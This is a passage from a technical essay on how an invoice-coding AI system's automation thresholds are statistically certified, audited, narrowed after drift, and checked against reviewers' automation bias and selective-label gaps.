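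Promotion decisions are much rarer, so careful review is more realistic. Six tasks with three promotions each would require 18 decisions, compared with 500 invoice approvals every month. The manager has time to spend an hour on each promotion and look at the model's worst mistakes. Setting the criteria before the test, as *MetaRoute-Bench* recommends, also makes it harder to approve a disappointing result. But there is little evidence on how well such decisions work in practice. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on medical AI, found limited direct evidence on how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models.

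If the system is already at the approval stage, a month's delay at the 30% threshold costs the invoice customer only about $60. But a supplier with 1,000 such customers would see $60,000 a month in unnecessary work, and many of the decisions would concern low-stakes, reversible tasks on which a manager has nothing to add.

For those tasks, the manager could authorise a range in advance. The system might be allowed to code regular bills on its own, up to the 30% threshold, as soon as it passes an agreed test, without another signature. This removes the delay but also the manager's chance to notice a problem at the last moment. The permission would therefore have to list the events that cancel it, including a switch to a new chart of accounts.

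## How many reviewed cases are enough, and for how long

A manager who authorises automation in advance has to specify the test that the system must pass. The simplest test asks for a run of accepted cases without a single error. Suppose the true selective risk at a threshold is ε. The chance that the model gets n independent cases right is then (1 − ε)ⁿ. The run should be long enough that a threshold exactly at the limit would complete it no more than 5% of the time, which gives

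n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ε).

| Limit on selective risk | Clean cases needed at 95% confidence | Time at 150 accepted invoices a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 1 month |
| 1% | 299 | 2 months |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 20 months |

The number of reviewed cases needed is approximately 3 divided by the limit. Reviewed invoices count toward this number only if they are above the threshold, so at 30% coverage the invoice customer's 500 invoices a month supply 150.

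### Safe thresholds that fail the test

The 149-case test rejects most unsafe thresholds, but it also rejects many safe ones. The invoice customer's 30% threshold has a true risk of 0.5%, a quarter of the budget, yet its chance of a clean run is 0.995¹⁴⁹, or about 47%.

Using a larger sample and permitting a few errors makes a safe threshold less likely to fail by chance. The Clopper–Pearson bound, the standard exact limit for an error rate, gives the sample size needed for each number of permitted errors. This is the smallest sample in which a threshold with a 2% error rate would produce no more than that many errors at most 5% of the time.

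| Errors permitted | Accepted cases needed | Chance that a threshold with a 0.5% risk passes | Time at 150 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 47% | 1.0 months |
| 1 | 236 | 67% | 1.6 months |
| 2 | 313 | 79% | 2.1 months |
| 3 | 386 | 87% | 2.6 months |
| 4 | 456 | 92% | 3.0 months |

The supplier has to choose a row before seeing any results. If it started at the top and moved down a row after each failure, the chance of passing an unsafe threshold would exceed 5%.

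Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the chance in the third column the availability of a certificate. In *Available Guardrails*, they show that it depends mostly on the gap between the true error rate and the limit. With a 10% limit and a true rate of 5%, one group of cases needs 179 accepted examples for an 80% chance of passing. Fifty groups that must all satisfy the limit at once, with 95% confidence overall, need 450 each. If the true rate is 9%, those fifty groups need 13,407 each. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) shows the same effect in a system that diagnoses rare diseases. Certifying a 30% limit on errors would take about 50 answered cases, while a 20% limit would take about 2,660.

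To have an 80% chance of passing at the 2% budget, the invoice customer needs fewer than 400 accepted invoices if the true risk is 0.5%, nearly 1,000 if it is 1%, and about 4,500 if it is 1.5%. Collecting 4,500 would take 15 to 30 months, depending on coverage. No sample size is enough in every situation, so a supplier should estimate the true risk from shadow mode before promising a date.

All these figures assume independent cases, but invoices from the same vendor are related. A model that has learned to code one phone bill will probably code the next eleven correctly too. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, correct answers clustered by disease so strongly that the sample gave only about as much information as an independent sample a third of its size. By the same ratio, 149 clean invoices would count as about 51, which supports a limit of just under 6%. This adjustment matters most for vendors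 the customer has not used before. If the same vendors keep sending the same mix of invoices, the unadjusted count is a fair guide.

Counting related answers separately can falsely certify that a system meets its error limit. In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) had five models answer each question about a set of medical images. When they treated the five answers as independent, one confidence score appeared to certify 26.9% of answers at a 20% error limit. Treating each question as one case reduced this to 6.0%. On new questions, the threshold that had certified 26.9% gave an error rate of 20.9%, which exceeded the limit.

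### Rare account codes

The customer might want a separate certificate for each account code. For a code that appears five times a month, collecting 149 clean cases takes about 30 months, even if the model accepts every invoice. If the customer wants 95% confidence that all 40 certificates are correct, each code needs 331 clean cases, which takes five and a half years. By then the vendors and probably the chart of accounts will have changed.

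Grouping codes shortens the wait, because ten such codes bring in 50 invoices a month and can reach 149 in three months. Suppose the model is always right on nine of the codes and wrong 10% of the time on the tenth. The group's true error rate is then 1%, half the budget. The group would have a 22% chance of getting through 149 invoices without an error, and about an 80% chance of passing with a sample of about 1,000. The certificate would be correct for the group, but it would include a code with an error rate five times the budget.

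The harm from a wrong invoice code depends on the code. At five invoices a month, a 10% error rate means one wrong code every two months, which may not matter for office supplies but could for payroll taxes. It therefore makes sense to group codes whose errors have similar consequences, so that the average error rate doesn't hide serious errors among minor ones.

Choosing good groups from measured error rates is difficult. Priye and colleagues compared ways of merging groups across simulated datasets. When they used the true error rates, their best groupings certified on average 15.7 percentage points more of the cases than a simple division into groups of roughly equal size. The gain fell to 0.5 points when the rates were estimated from a limited sample, because the method chose groups whose error rates happened to be low in that sample. Proposing groupings on one part of the data and choosing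 among them on another recovered 6 points. But a random ordering of the codes, cut into groups of similar size, did nearly as well, and the median advantage over it was zero.

Many rare codes are not worth certifying. Approving a suggested code takes one minute, so a code that appears five times a month takes five minutes of approval a month. A prior from other customers could reduce the sample needed, but certification would still save little work.

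### Testing until something passes

The 5% chance of a false pass applies only to a single planned test. Suppose the 150 invoices for the 30% threshold arrive in four equal weekly batches, and the supplier checks every Friday whether the last four weeks were free of errors. If the true risk is 2%, exactly at the limit, the first check has about a 5% chance of passing. If the supplier keeps checking and starts automation at the first pass, the chance of passing at least once rises to 24% after 12 weekly batches and 74% after 48. Even at a true risk of 3%, where a single check would pass only 1% of the time, the chance over 48 batches is 28%.

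A team can do this without intending to cheat if it watches a dashboard and acts when the figures first look good, as *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) points out. One remedy is to commit to a single test on a fixed date, and another is to use the running bet from the strict view, which stays valid however often the supplier checks the results. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* tested a version of this bet on 8,000 simulated streams of 500 cases, all with a success rate exactly at the limit. Across six bet sizes, the highest false-pass rate was 4.7%, against a permitted 5%. For the invoice customer, a well-sized bet on one threshold would need about 370 accepted invoices on average at 95% confidence, close to the 386 in the plan that permits three errors.

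Trying many thresholds on the same cases causes a similar problem, because the supplier is likely to pick one whose error rate was low by chance. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested this by choosing the most permissive threshold whose observed error rate was within 20%. On new questions, 14 of 36 thresholds chosen this way broke the limit. When they instead required a statistical bound on the error rate to stay within 20%, 1 of 20 thresholds broke it. A standard confidence threshold of 0.8, chosen without local data, broke the limit in 12 of the 28 settings where it accepted any answers.

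If the supplier divides the permitted 5% among the thresholds, as Khosravi and Huo did, each of 15 thresholds needs 283 clean cases instead of 149, and each of 100 needs 377. Testing the thresholds in a fixed order, as Kotte did, avoids this increase. In *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026), a fixed order cut the minimum sample at a 10% limit from about 350 examples to about 120. Both figures use Hoeffding's margin. At that paper's 90% confidence, the clean-run formula needs only 22 cases for one threshold.

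A third remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of cases and test it on another. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) proves that the test on the second set needs no correction, however many thresholds the supplier tried on the first. But the cases used to choose the threshold can't count as evidence for it.

### What 30, 50 or 100 cases can support

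Some published rules for widening automation use far smaller samples. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) proposes criteria for AI agents that help release software, for example by deciding whether to withdraw a faulty update. The stages resemble those for invoices, except that an agent first acts alone only within narrow limits and later more widely, with a kill switch and continuous auditing. The last column below gives the upper 95% confidence limit on the true error rate when an agent barely passes.

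| Promotion | Criterion | Worst result that passes | True error rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| To acting with approval | 85% accuracy over 30 recommendations | 4 errors | 28% |
| To acting alone within narrow limits | 90% agreement with approvers over 50 actions | 5 disagreements | 20% |
| To acting alone more widely | 95% success over 100 releases | 5 failures | 10% |
| To acting alone more widely | No policy violations over the same 100 releases | 0 violations | 3% |

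The first criterion is lenient, since an agent that is wrong 20% of the time has about a 26% chance of meeting it. That may be acceptable, because a person still approves every action at the next stage and a weak agent mostly wastes the approver's time. The second criterion is riskier because it removes approval based on 50 actions and measures agreement with the approvers, who may have missed the agent's mistakes.

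An agent that breaks policy in 1% of releases would still meet the requirement of no violations in 100 releases 37% of the time. One of the violations Baqar and colleagues want to prevent is releasing software with a known critical security flaw. For a company that makes ten releases a day, a 3% violation rate would mean about two violations a week. Supporting a limit of 0.1% would take 2,995 clean releases, so a fixed rule that blocks any release with a known critical flaw is a better safeguard than a record of 100 clean releases.

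In their case study, Baqar and colleagues describe promotion on a fixed schedule, with two weeks of recommendations, two weeks of approval and four weeks of narrow autonomy. Such a schedule is easy to plan, but the evidence it yields depends on how many decisions arrive in those weeks.

### Choose on one sample, qualify on another

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework from the AI company Scale AI for deciding how much human review an agent needs. The researchers tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, the system answers a question about a patient's record and states its confidence. For example, it might be asked whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan.

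They used 375 audits to choose a confidence threshold for each system, then froze it and tested it on the other 375. The target was that the system and its human reviewers together should be right on at least 76% of audits:

reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h.

Here c is coverage, a is the accuracy of the answers the system gives alone, and h is the accuracy of human review. A system qualified only if the lower 95% confidence limit on its reliability reached 76%.

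GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of the first 375 audits correctly and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. But to qualify, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of audits to people, while Sonnet 5 had to send only 29.6%. A customer would need about a quarter less review with Sonnet 5 because its stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones more clearly.

Across a range of targets, only 46% of thresholds that just met the target on the first sample qualified on the second. When Chatrath and colleagues aimed five percentage points above the target on the first sample, 95% qualified. Even then, a system called GLM-5.2 failed at the 76% target. Its measured reliability was 76.2%, but the lower limit was 72.5%. Under their rules, a supplier that changes the threshold must test it on new cases, not on the same 375 audits.

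Reliability is a much weaker guarantee than an error budget for automated cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, since the study did not include any reviews. Working back from the reported reliability, about 16% of the answers Sonnet 5 gave without review were wrong, as were about 22% of GPT-5.4's. Both systems could still qualify because the reviewers' assumed accuracy raised overall reliability. If reviewers had been right less than about 80% of the time, GPT-5.4 would not have qualified.

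A second sample of 375 would also be too small for the invoice customer at 30% coverage. About 112 of the invoices would be above the threshold, fewer than the 149 needed to meet a 2% limit even with no errors.

### Dividing the cases between training and testing

Researchers have studied how to divide reviewed cases between training and testing when labelling large datasets automatically. In such a system, people label some of the data, a model labels the items it is confident about, and people then label more of the rest. *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling* (Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues, 2022) examines how many human-labelled items the system must set aside to choose its confidence threshold.

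A poor model can provably still label part of the data accurately if the threshold is good, but the number of test items needed can become the main cost. The number needed to bring the measured error rate within a given distance of the true rate grows with the inverse square of that distance, so halving the distance takes about four times as many items. With too few items, there is at least a one in four chance that the true rate exceeds the measured rate by more than the chosen distance.

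Their experiments also show why a margin for luck matters. On a task with a 10% error limit, they set a separate threshold for each of 200 kinds of image.

| Test images | Error without a margin | Coverage without a margin | Error with a margin | Coverage with a margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | No images labelled | 0% | No images labelled | 0% |
| 6,000 | 14.2% | 17% | 10.6% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 13.4% | 44% | 9.0% | 32% |

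With 2,000 test images, about ten of each kind, the system labelled nothing. Coverage rose with more images, but without a margin the error rate stayed well above the limit even at 10,000. The margin in these experiments was only a quarter of the estimated standard deviation, a rule of thumb with no fixed confidence level. This margin kept the error rate just within the limit at 10,000 images, but not at 6,000.

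By contrast, when Vishwakarma and colleagues raised the number of training images from 2,000 to 10,000 and kept 10,000 test images, coverage rose from about 18% to 32% while the error rate stayed near 9%. With enough test cases, a weak model labels less of the data but does not necessarily have a higher error rate.

The best way to divide a small supply of cases between improving the model's confidence score and certifying it depends on how good the score already is. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used half of 1,000 labelled questions to build a new confidence score for each model and kept the other half for certification. Over all five models together, this raised certified coverage from 6.8% to 37.6% at a 20% error limit. With 500 questions and one model whose score was already good, using every question for certification covered 48.7% of answers, while splitting them covered 5.1%. Neither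 approach certified anything at a 5% error limit.

A new supplier without a usable model has to train one first. But if a borrowed model already ranks a customer's invoices well, the customer's first few hundred reviewed cases are probably more useful for testing the model than for training it.

### How a certificate goes out of date

A certificate applies to one model, one threshold and one mix of cases. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, a certificate remains in place once the running bet has passed, whatever happens later. This is mathematically correct, because the bet tests a claim about the cases observed up to that point, but the certificate doesn't show that the model is still safe.

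Retraining is the clearest reason to test again, since a new version can give different answers and confidence scores. A supplier that retrains every month could never finish the 386-case plan on one version before the next arrives, because the plan takes 2.6 months. The supplier can keep using the certified version while the new one runs in shadow mode, or test the new version on stored invoices left out of its training data. However, using the same stored invoices to approve every version brings back the problem of testing until something passes.

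New vendors change the mix of cases. Suppose the model is wrong on 0.5% of accepted invoices from familiar vendors and 10% of those from new vendors. The overall error rate exceeds 2% once new vendors account for more than about 16% of accepted invoices. A company that opens a second office could reach that share in a month.

The test may contain no seasonal cases. A certificate based on invoices from February to April does not cover year-end bonuses or annual tax adjustments. If 30 of December's 150 accepted invoices are seasonal and the model miscodes 20% of them, December's error rate is 4.4%. The rate over the whole year is only 0.8%, so the breach would not show in an annual average. Until the system has processed a full year of invoices, the supplier can keep at the approval stage any cases that have no counterpart in the test sample.

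A rule change can have the largest effect in the shortest time. If the customer moves a type of expense to a new account, and that type makes up 5% of accepted invoices, the error rate immediately rises from 0.5% to about 5.5%. The invoices look the same as before, and the model's confidence scores stay just as high.

Experiments on other tasks confirm that a certificate may not hold when the task changes. In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) certified rules that stop a language model's reasoning early to save computation. Stopping early was allowed to turn a correct answer into a wrong one on at most 5% of questions. When a rule was applied to a different set of questions, it exceeded that limit in 18 of 44 cases. Recalibrating on the new questions brought the loss within 5% every time.

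According to Chatrath and colleagues, how much retesting a change requires depends on what it affects. If the customer changes only its target or the cost of review, the supplier can recalculate from existing records. If the customer changes what counts as a correct answer, the supplier can rescore stored results, provided they contain the necessary information. If the model, its tools or the cases change, the supplier has to rerun the system and retest it. Renaming accounts in a chart of accounts would therefore need little work, but splitting an account in two would require a person to recode old invoices.

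The original test can also leave room for change. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026), a paper on automatic control systems, sets the certified limit below the risk the operator will tolerate. The certificate supports continued use until the possible increase in risk exceeds the difference. The invoice customer could certify at 1% and keep the other percentage point of the risk it tolerates as an allowance for drift. But the stricter limit takes more reviewed cases to certify. A threshold with a true risk of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of producing the 299 clean cases required, and a test it had an 80% chance of passing would take nearly 2,000 accepted invoices, or 13 months.

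### Watching for drift with few labels

The supplier can track some signs of drift every day without any labels: the share of invoices from new vendors, the average confidence score and the abstention rate. These signs don't reveal a change of rules, because the invoices look the same. The invoices that the system still passes to people can reveal such a change, since reviewers will start to use codes that differ from the model's predictions. But neither source measures the error rate on the automated invoices.

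Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, combine unlabelled signs with a small random sample of recent cases. Their system works in four steps:

1. It compares recent cases with older ones and estimates what kind of drift is most likely, such as a change in the cases or in the correct answers.
2. It requests labels for a random sample of recent cases, with a larger sample when drift seems likely.
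3. It calculates an upper limit on the current error rate, equal to the rate in the sample plus a margin that shrinks as the sample grows.
4. If that limit is within the error budget, it continues and makes cheap corrections if needed. Otherwise it passes cases to people and schedules a return to an earlier model or retraining.

The test used a stream of tissue images whose source changed from one hospital to another, with a 20% limit on the error rate. Retraining carried a penalty of 12 units, returning to an earlier model 1.5, passing cases to people 0.3 and each label 0.05.

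| Approach | Safety violations | Recovery time after drift | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise an alarm but do nothing | 46 | 210 | 3.2 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 9 | 96 | 41.5 |
| Choose actions without the upper limit | 7 | 98 | 18.7 |
| Full system | 0 | 62 | 24.6 |

The full system was safer and cheaper than scheduled retraining. The comparison with the third row is more informative because it isolates the value of the labelled sample, which removed the last seven violations but raised the cost by about a third. The prices favour caution, though, because passing cases to people costs only as much as six labels, which may be far too little for a business that handles thousands of cases a day.

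Checking is also much easier with the 20% limit than with the invoice customer's 2% error budget, which is too tight for a small customer to verify continuously in practice. For the supplier to be 95% confident that last month's 150 automated invoices contained no more than three errors, people would have to review 79 of them, more than half, and find no mistakes. Judging three months together reduces this to 116 of 450, about a quarter, but a sudden change could then go unnoticed for longer.

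### When to narrow the scope again

One way to reduce review work is to certify automation once, then continue it until there is evidence of a problem. For example, reviewers could audit 30 randomly chosen automated invoices a month, and the supplier could narrow the scope of automation if reviewers find two or more errors within three months.

| True error rate | Chance of two or more errors in the first month | Chance of two or more errors over three months |
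|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1% | 7.5% |
| 4% | 34% | 88% |
| 10% | 82% | Over 99% |

This rule would detect a jump to 10% quickly and rarely interrupt a healthy system. It would take three months to detect a rise to 4%, and in that time the model would miscode about 18 invoices instead of two or three. A customer whose errors are expensive should audit more to shorten that delay.

When the supplier knows about a change, such as a new chart of accounts, it should narrow the scope of automation on the day the change takes effect rather than wait for the audit to find two mistakes. It can keep automating the categories that the change doesn't affect, since a change to travel expenses gives no reason to doubt the coding of rent. For new vendors, the supplier can set a standing rule, such as requiring approval for the first few invoices from each. These limits apply alongside the demotion rules in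 staged schemes.

Since narrowing brings back reviewers' answers on all 150 invoices above the old threshold each month, the supplier can begin a new test at once. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* goes further and starts a new test at regular intervals, before anything has gone wrong. Each test uses only the observations since its own start, and unfinished tests continue in parallel. To stop the repeated tests from producing false passes, the r-th test receives a smaller share of the permitted error δ:

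δᵣ = δ / (2.11 × (r + 1) × ln²(r + 1)).

With δ at 5%, the first clean-run test at a 2% limit needs 184 cases instead of 149, and the twelfth needs 406. The increase is modest for a customer that renews its certificate once a year. But a customer that renews monthly would need 406 clean cases by the end of the first year, which is almost three months of accepted invoices. A threshold with a true risk of 0.5% would produce a clean run that long only about 13% of the time.

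## Whether the reviewed record shows the true error rate

The tests described so far rely on people's reviews, which can mislead a supplier in two ways. Reviewers may overlook the model's errors, making it look more accurate than it is. The feedback is also one-sided, since the system's errors on the invoices it handles alone never enter the record.

Suppose the model is wrong on 5% of the invoices above some threshold, and reviewers who can see its suggested code miss 60% of the wrong ones. Then

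recorded error rate = true error rate × share of errors caught = 5% × 40% = 2%,

which just meets the invoice customer's budget. At 80% coverage, where the true error rate is 6%, the record would show 2.4%. A supplier might think that coverage was almost acceptable, although it would put 24 wrong codes in the ledger each month instead of the six that the budget allows at 60% coverage.

Missed errors weaken certificates in the same proportion. A run of 149 reviews without a correction normally supports a 2% limit on the error rate at 95% confidence, but if reviewers miss 60% of errors, it supports only a 5% limit. A supplier who knew the miss rate could still support the 2% limit by requiring 373 reviews without a correction, or 748 if reviewers missed 80% of errors.

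Random miscoding by reviewers, as in the strict view's example, makes the model look worse than it is. A reviewer who accepts a wrong suggestion makes the model look better than it is, because the record shows no disagreement. The supplier therefore needs to know how often reviewers make the same mistakes as the model. An overall figure for reviewer accuracy, like the 90% that Chatrath and colleagues assumed, doesn't show this.

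### How often people accept a wrong suggestion

In an experiment similar to checking invoice codes, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people recruited online to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the AI's suggestions themselves and planted several kinds of error.

| Planted error | Share of errors caught |
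|---|---|
| A misspelt figure, such as one with two digits confused | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| A figure that broke the reporting rules | 31% |

A wrong account code is usually most like the third kind, because the code exists and looks plausible, and only someone who knows the customer's rules can tell that it is wrong. At a 31% catch rate, a true error rate of 5% would appear as about 1.6%. A bookkeeper should catch more errors than people who had just read a short tutorial. But four of the seven suggestions that Beck and colleagues used to score each person were wrong, so participants had far more reason to be suspicious than someone checking a model that is wrong 2% of the time.

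The design of the review form also affected the record. Half the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and this group rejected fewer suggestions, both right and wrong, than the others did. The two groups were about equally accurate, but a supplier counting corrections would have concluded that the model was better in the first group. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did.

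Reviewers can't reliably tell when they have missed something. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers an AI agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden fault. The code passed the checks provided, which the instructions warned covered only basic functions. The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults and left the other 43 (61%) in place. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

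Expertise makes reviewers less likely to accept wrong suggestions, but they still often do. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Training in the use of AI doesn't fully prevent such errors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output. Those who received wrong advice on three of six cases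 scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those who received unaltered advice.

Other specialists have done better. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which 6.5% of an AI's responses contained clinically significant invented details. One was a heart abnormality that the patient's scan report didn't mention. The cardiologists overseeing the AI noticed most of these inventions, and the cardiologists and AI together made fewer errors overall. Beck and colleagues' participants were likewise good at catching errors they could check against the document in front of them.

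The errors in all these experiments were more common than a well-performing invoice model's would be, and reviewers have less reason to check when errors are rarer. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example in which checking all nine figures in a financial brief takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours. In that case, checking every figure is worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error. Checking only some of the figures misses many faulty briefs. In a test, an AI reviewer caught 32% of them when it could look up one figure, 48% when it could look up three, and all of them when it could look up nine.

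The invoice customer's reviewers are in the same position. A one-minute check is worth its cost only when the chance of an error is above about 1.4%, and the error rate for invoices above the 30% threshold is 0.5%. Reviewers who approve those invoices without reading them save the customer money, but their approvals don't show that the codes are right. As the model improves, reviewers have less reason to check, so they may miss a larger share of the errors. Weber and Taneja, whose promotion formula relies on a low correction rate, acknowledge that a low rate can also mean the reviewer has stopped checking carefully.

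### Wrong approvals become training data

The system stores each approved code as a correct answer. At the approval stage, the invoice model suggests a wrong code for 75 of the 500 invoices each month. If reviewers miss 60% of these errors, 45 wrong codes enter the reviewed cases each month, and the model's recorded accuracy is 94% when its true accuracy is 85%.

Suppose the model codes office snacks as business meals and a reviewer approves several of these invoices. After retraining, the model learns the mistake as the customer's rule and may become more confident in it. If its confidence rises above the threshold, the system codes snacks automatically and reviewers no longer see those invoices. A system that looks up similar past cases can repeat the mistake even without retraining. Testing on held-out invoices doesn't reveal the mistake if they carry the same wrong labels, because the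 model's errors are then scored as correct.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much showing annotators a model's answers can inflate its score. They recruited 410 people to label quotations from community conversations by theme, with five people for each quotation. When the annotators worked without help, the majority chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had given. When other annotators could see GPT-4's labels, the majority chose between 81% and 87% of them. GPT-4's F1 score against the majority's labels rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its answers had not changed.

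The themes were open to interpretation, so some annotators may have been right to change their minds. Account codes leave less room for opinion, so the effect on invoices is probably smaller. But a supplier has the same problem if it tests a model against labels that people chose while looking at the model's suggestions. Reviewers' random mistakes do less harm to training because they are spread over many codes, whereas wrong suggestions that reviewers accept repeat the model's own errors.

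### Blind review, double review and planted errors

In a blind review, a person codes the invoice without seeing the model's suggestion, and a program then compares the two codes. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) used this order in a large labelling project. Annotators saw the model's answer only after recording their own, and an expert then settled the disagreements. The expert mattered because the model sometimes found examples that the annotators had overlooked. For invoices, an expert's review would prevent a reviewer's mistake from being counted as a model error.

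Comparing the model's answers with the reviewer's can't reveal an invoice that both got wrong in the same way. If the model is wrong on 5% of invoices and a blind reviewer on 1%, and their mistakes are unrelated, this happens on at most one invoice in 2,000. The real figure is likely to be higher because some invoices confuse both people and models.

Reviewing all 500 invoices blind would remove any saving from the model's suggestions, but reviewing a sample of 30 blind takes only an hour and a half.

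Double review, in which two people check the same invoice, works well only if they miss different errors. If each misses 60% of the wrong codes independently, together they miss 36%, and a true error rate of 5% appears as 3.2%. Reviewers who see the same suggestion are unlikely to miss errors independently. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, the share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to 38% when the form highlighted those labels in advance. Someone who saw only the five matching answers might take them as strong evidence that the label was correct.

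The overlap between two blind reviewers' findings can also be used to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose one finds 12 wrong codes, the other finds 10, and 8 are the same. The second reviewer found two thirds of the first reviewer's 12, so probably found about two thirds of all the wrong codes. That suggests a total of 15, of which the reviewers have found 14 and missed one. If some errors are hard for both to see, the estimate will be too low.

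Adding reviewers won't reveal an error if the information needed to recognise it is missing. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. The best system found 71 errors, and all of them together found 93. The remaining seven were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from the paper. A person given only an invoice faces the same difficulty if the correct code depends on whether the director or the business paid.

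The supplier can also measure how carefully people review by planting errors. It gives some invoices a deliberately wrong suggestion, records how many the reviewers correct, and restores the right code before anything reaches the ledger. Dividing the recorded error rate by the share of planted errors caught gives an estimate of the true rate. If reviewers catch eight of 20 planted errors, a recorded rate of 2% gives an estimated true rate of 5%. But with only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be from 19% to 64% at 95% confidence, so the true error rate could be from about 3% to 10%.

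The result also depends on how obvious the planted errors are. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They detected 29% of planted errors when the rating was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four. Even when they doubted the AI's rating, they often left their own unchanged. They revised 21% of their ratings after seeing a planted error and 17% after a correct output. A supplier should therefore plant mistakes that the model has made, and count only the codes that reviewers change.

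Planted errors may make reviewers more alert, though perhaps not for long. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 that came after an intervening task with correct code. The samples are small, but they suggest that planting an error every few months would do little for everyday vigilance, even if it gave a useful measurement.

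For the invoice customer, blind review is the best way to estimate the model's error rate, because it doesn't depend on a guess about how many errors reviewers miss. Planted errors are more useful for checking whether the approval stage keeps errors out of the ledger.

### Automated invoices produce no labels

Even perfect reviewers can't correct an invoice they never see. In machine learning, Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised this in 2017 as the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines whether anyone learns the correct answer. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with Lakkaraju and colleagues' main example, bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody can observe whether that person would have missed the court date or committed another crime. A model tested only on released defendants may perform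 differently on detained defendants.

Medical researchers have long called a similar problem verification bias. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong when only some patients receive the definitive examination, because doctors don't choose those patients at random.

A threshold creates the same gap automatically. In the lending example of *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a lender sees repayment outcomes only for applicants whose scores are high enough to get a loan. The invoice customer's feedback is one-sided in the other direction, because only invoices that score below the threshold get labels.

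| Coverage | Invoices people still review | Model errors among them | Error rate on reviewed invoices | Error rate on automated invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 75 | 15% | None automated |
| 30% | 350 | 74 | 21% | 0.5% |
| 60% | 200 | 69 | 35% | 2% |
| 80% | 100 | 51 | 51% | 6% |

The model is the same in every row, but a supplier who judged it by the reviewed invoices would think it was getting worse as coverage grew, because the invoices left for people are the hard ones. The record would also not show a real decline in accuracy on automated invoices. If the error rate on the 300 automated invoices rose from 2% to 6% while the others stayed the same, reviewers would still find 69 errors a month.

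*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that researchers can statistically adjust for which cases received labels if the available data include everything that influenced the selection. They can't do so if the selection depended on something unrecorded, such as a judge's impression of a defendant. The invoice supplier knows what determined the selection, since the threshold uses only the confidence score. But no invoice above the threshold receives a label, so the supplier has no labeled invoices from that group to weight more heavily. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, likewise find that standard corrections often fail even when the data include every influence on the decision.

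The supplier could extrapolate from invoices just below the threshold to those above it. This requires an assumption about how errors change with the score, which is least reliable when the model has started giving high scores to wrong predictions. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) uses this kind of extrapolation and states that, without further assumptions, the labelled cases do not determine a model's average error.

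*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes another way to evaluate models, in which Lakkaraju and colleagues exploit differences between human decision-makers. Lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would detain, which reveals outcomes that detention would have hidden. A software threshold applies the same rule to every invoice, so the supplier has to create such differences by randomly sending a person some of the invoices it would otherwise automate.

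### Gangrade's learner and its random reviews

Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021), in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, study how much random review a system needs when it sees the correct answer only after abstaining. Their learner starts with a list of N rules, which for the invoice customer could be 15 thresholds. The list also includes a rule that always abstains. The learner then handles each case as follows:

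1. It looks up what each remaining rule would do with the case. If they all abstain, it passes the case to a person.
2. If any remaining rule would act, the learner tosses a weighted coin. With probability p, it abstains all the same, sees the correct answer and permanently discards every rule that would have given a wrong one.
3. Otherwise it gives an answer that one of the remaining rules proposes, and receives no feedback.

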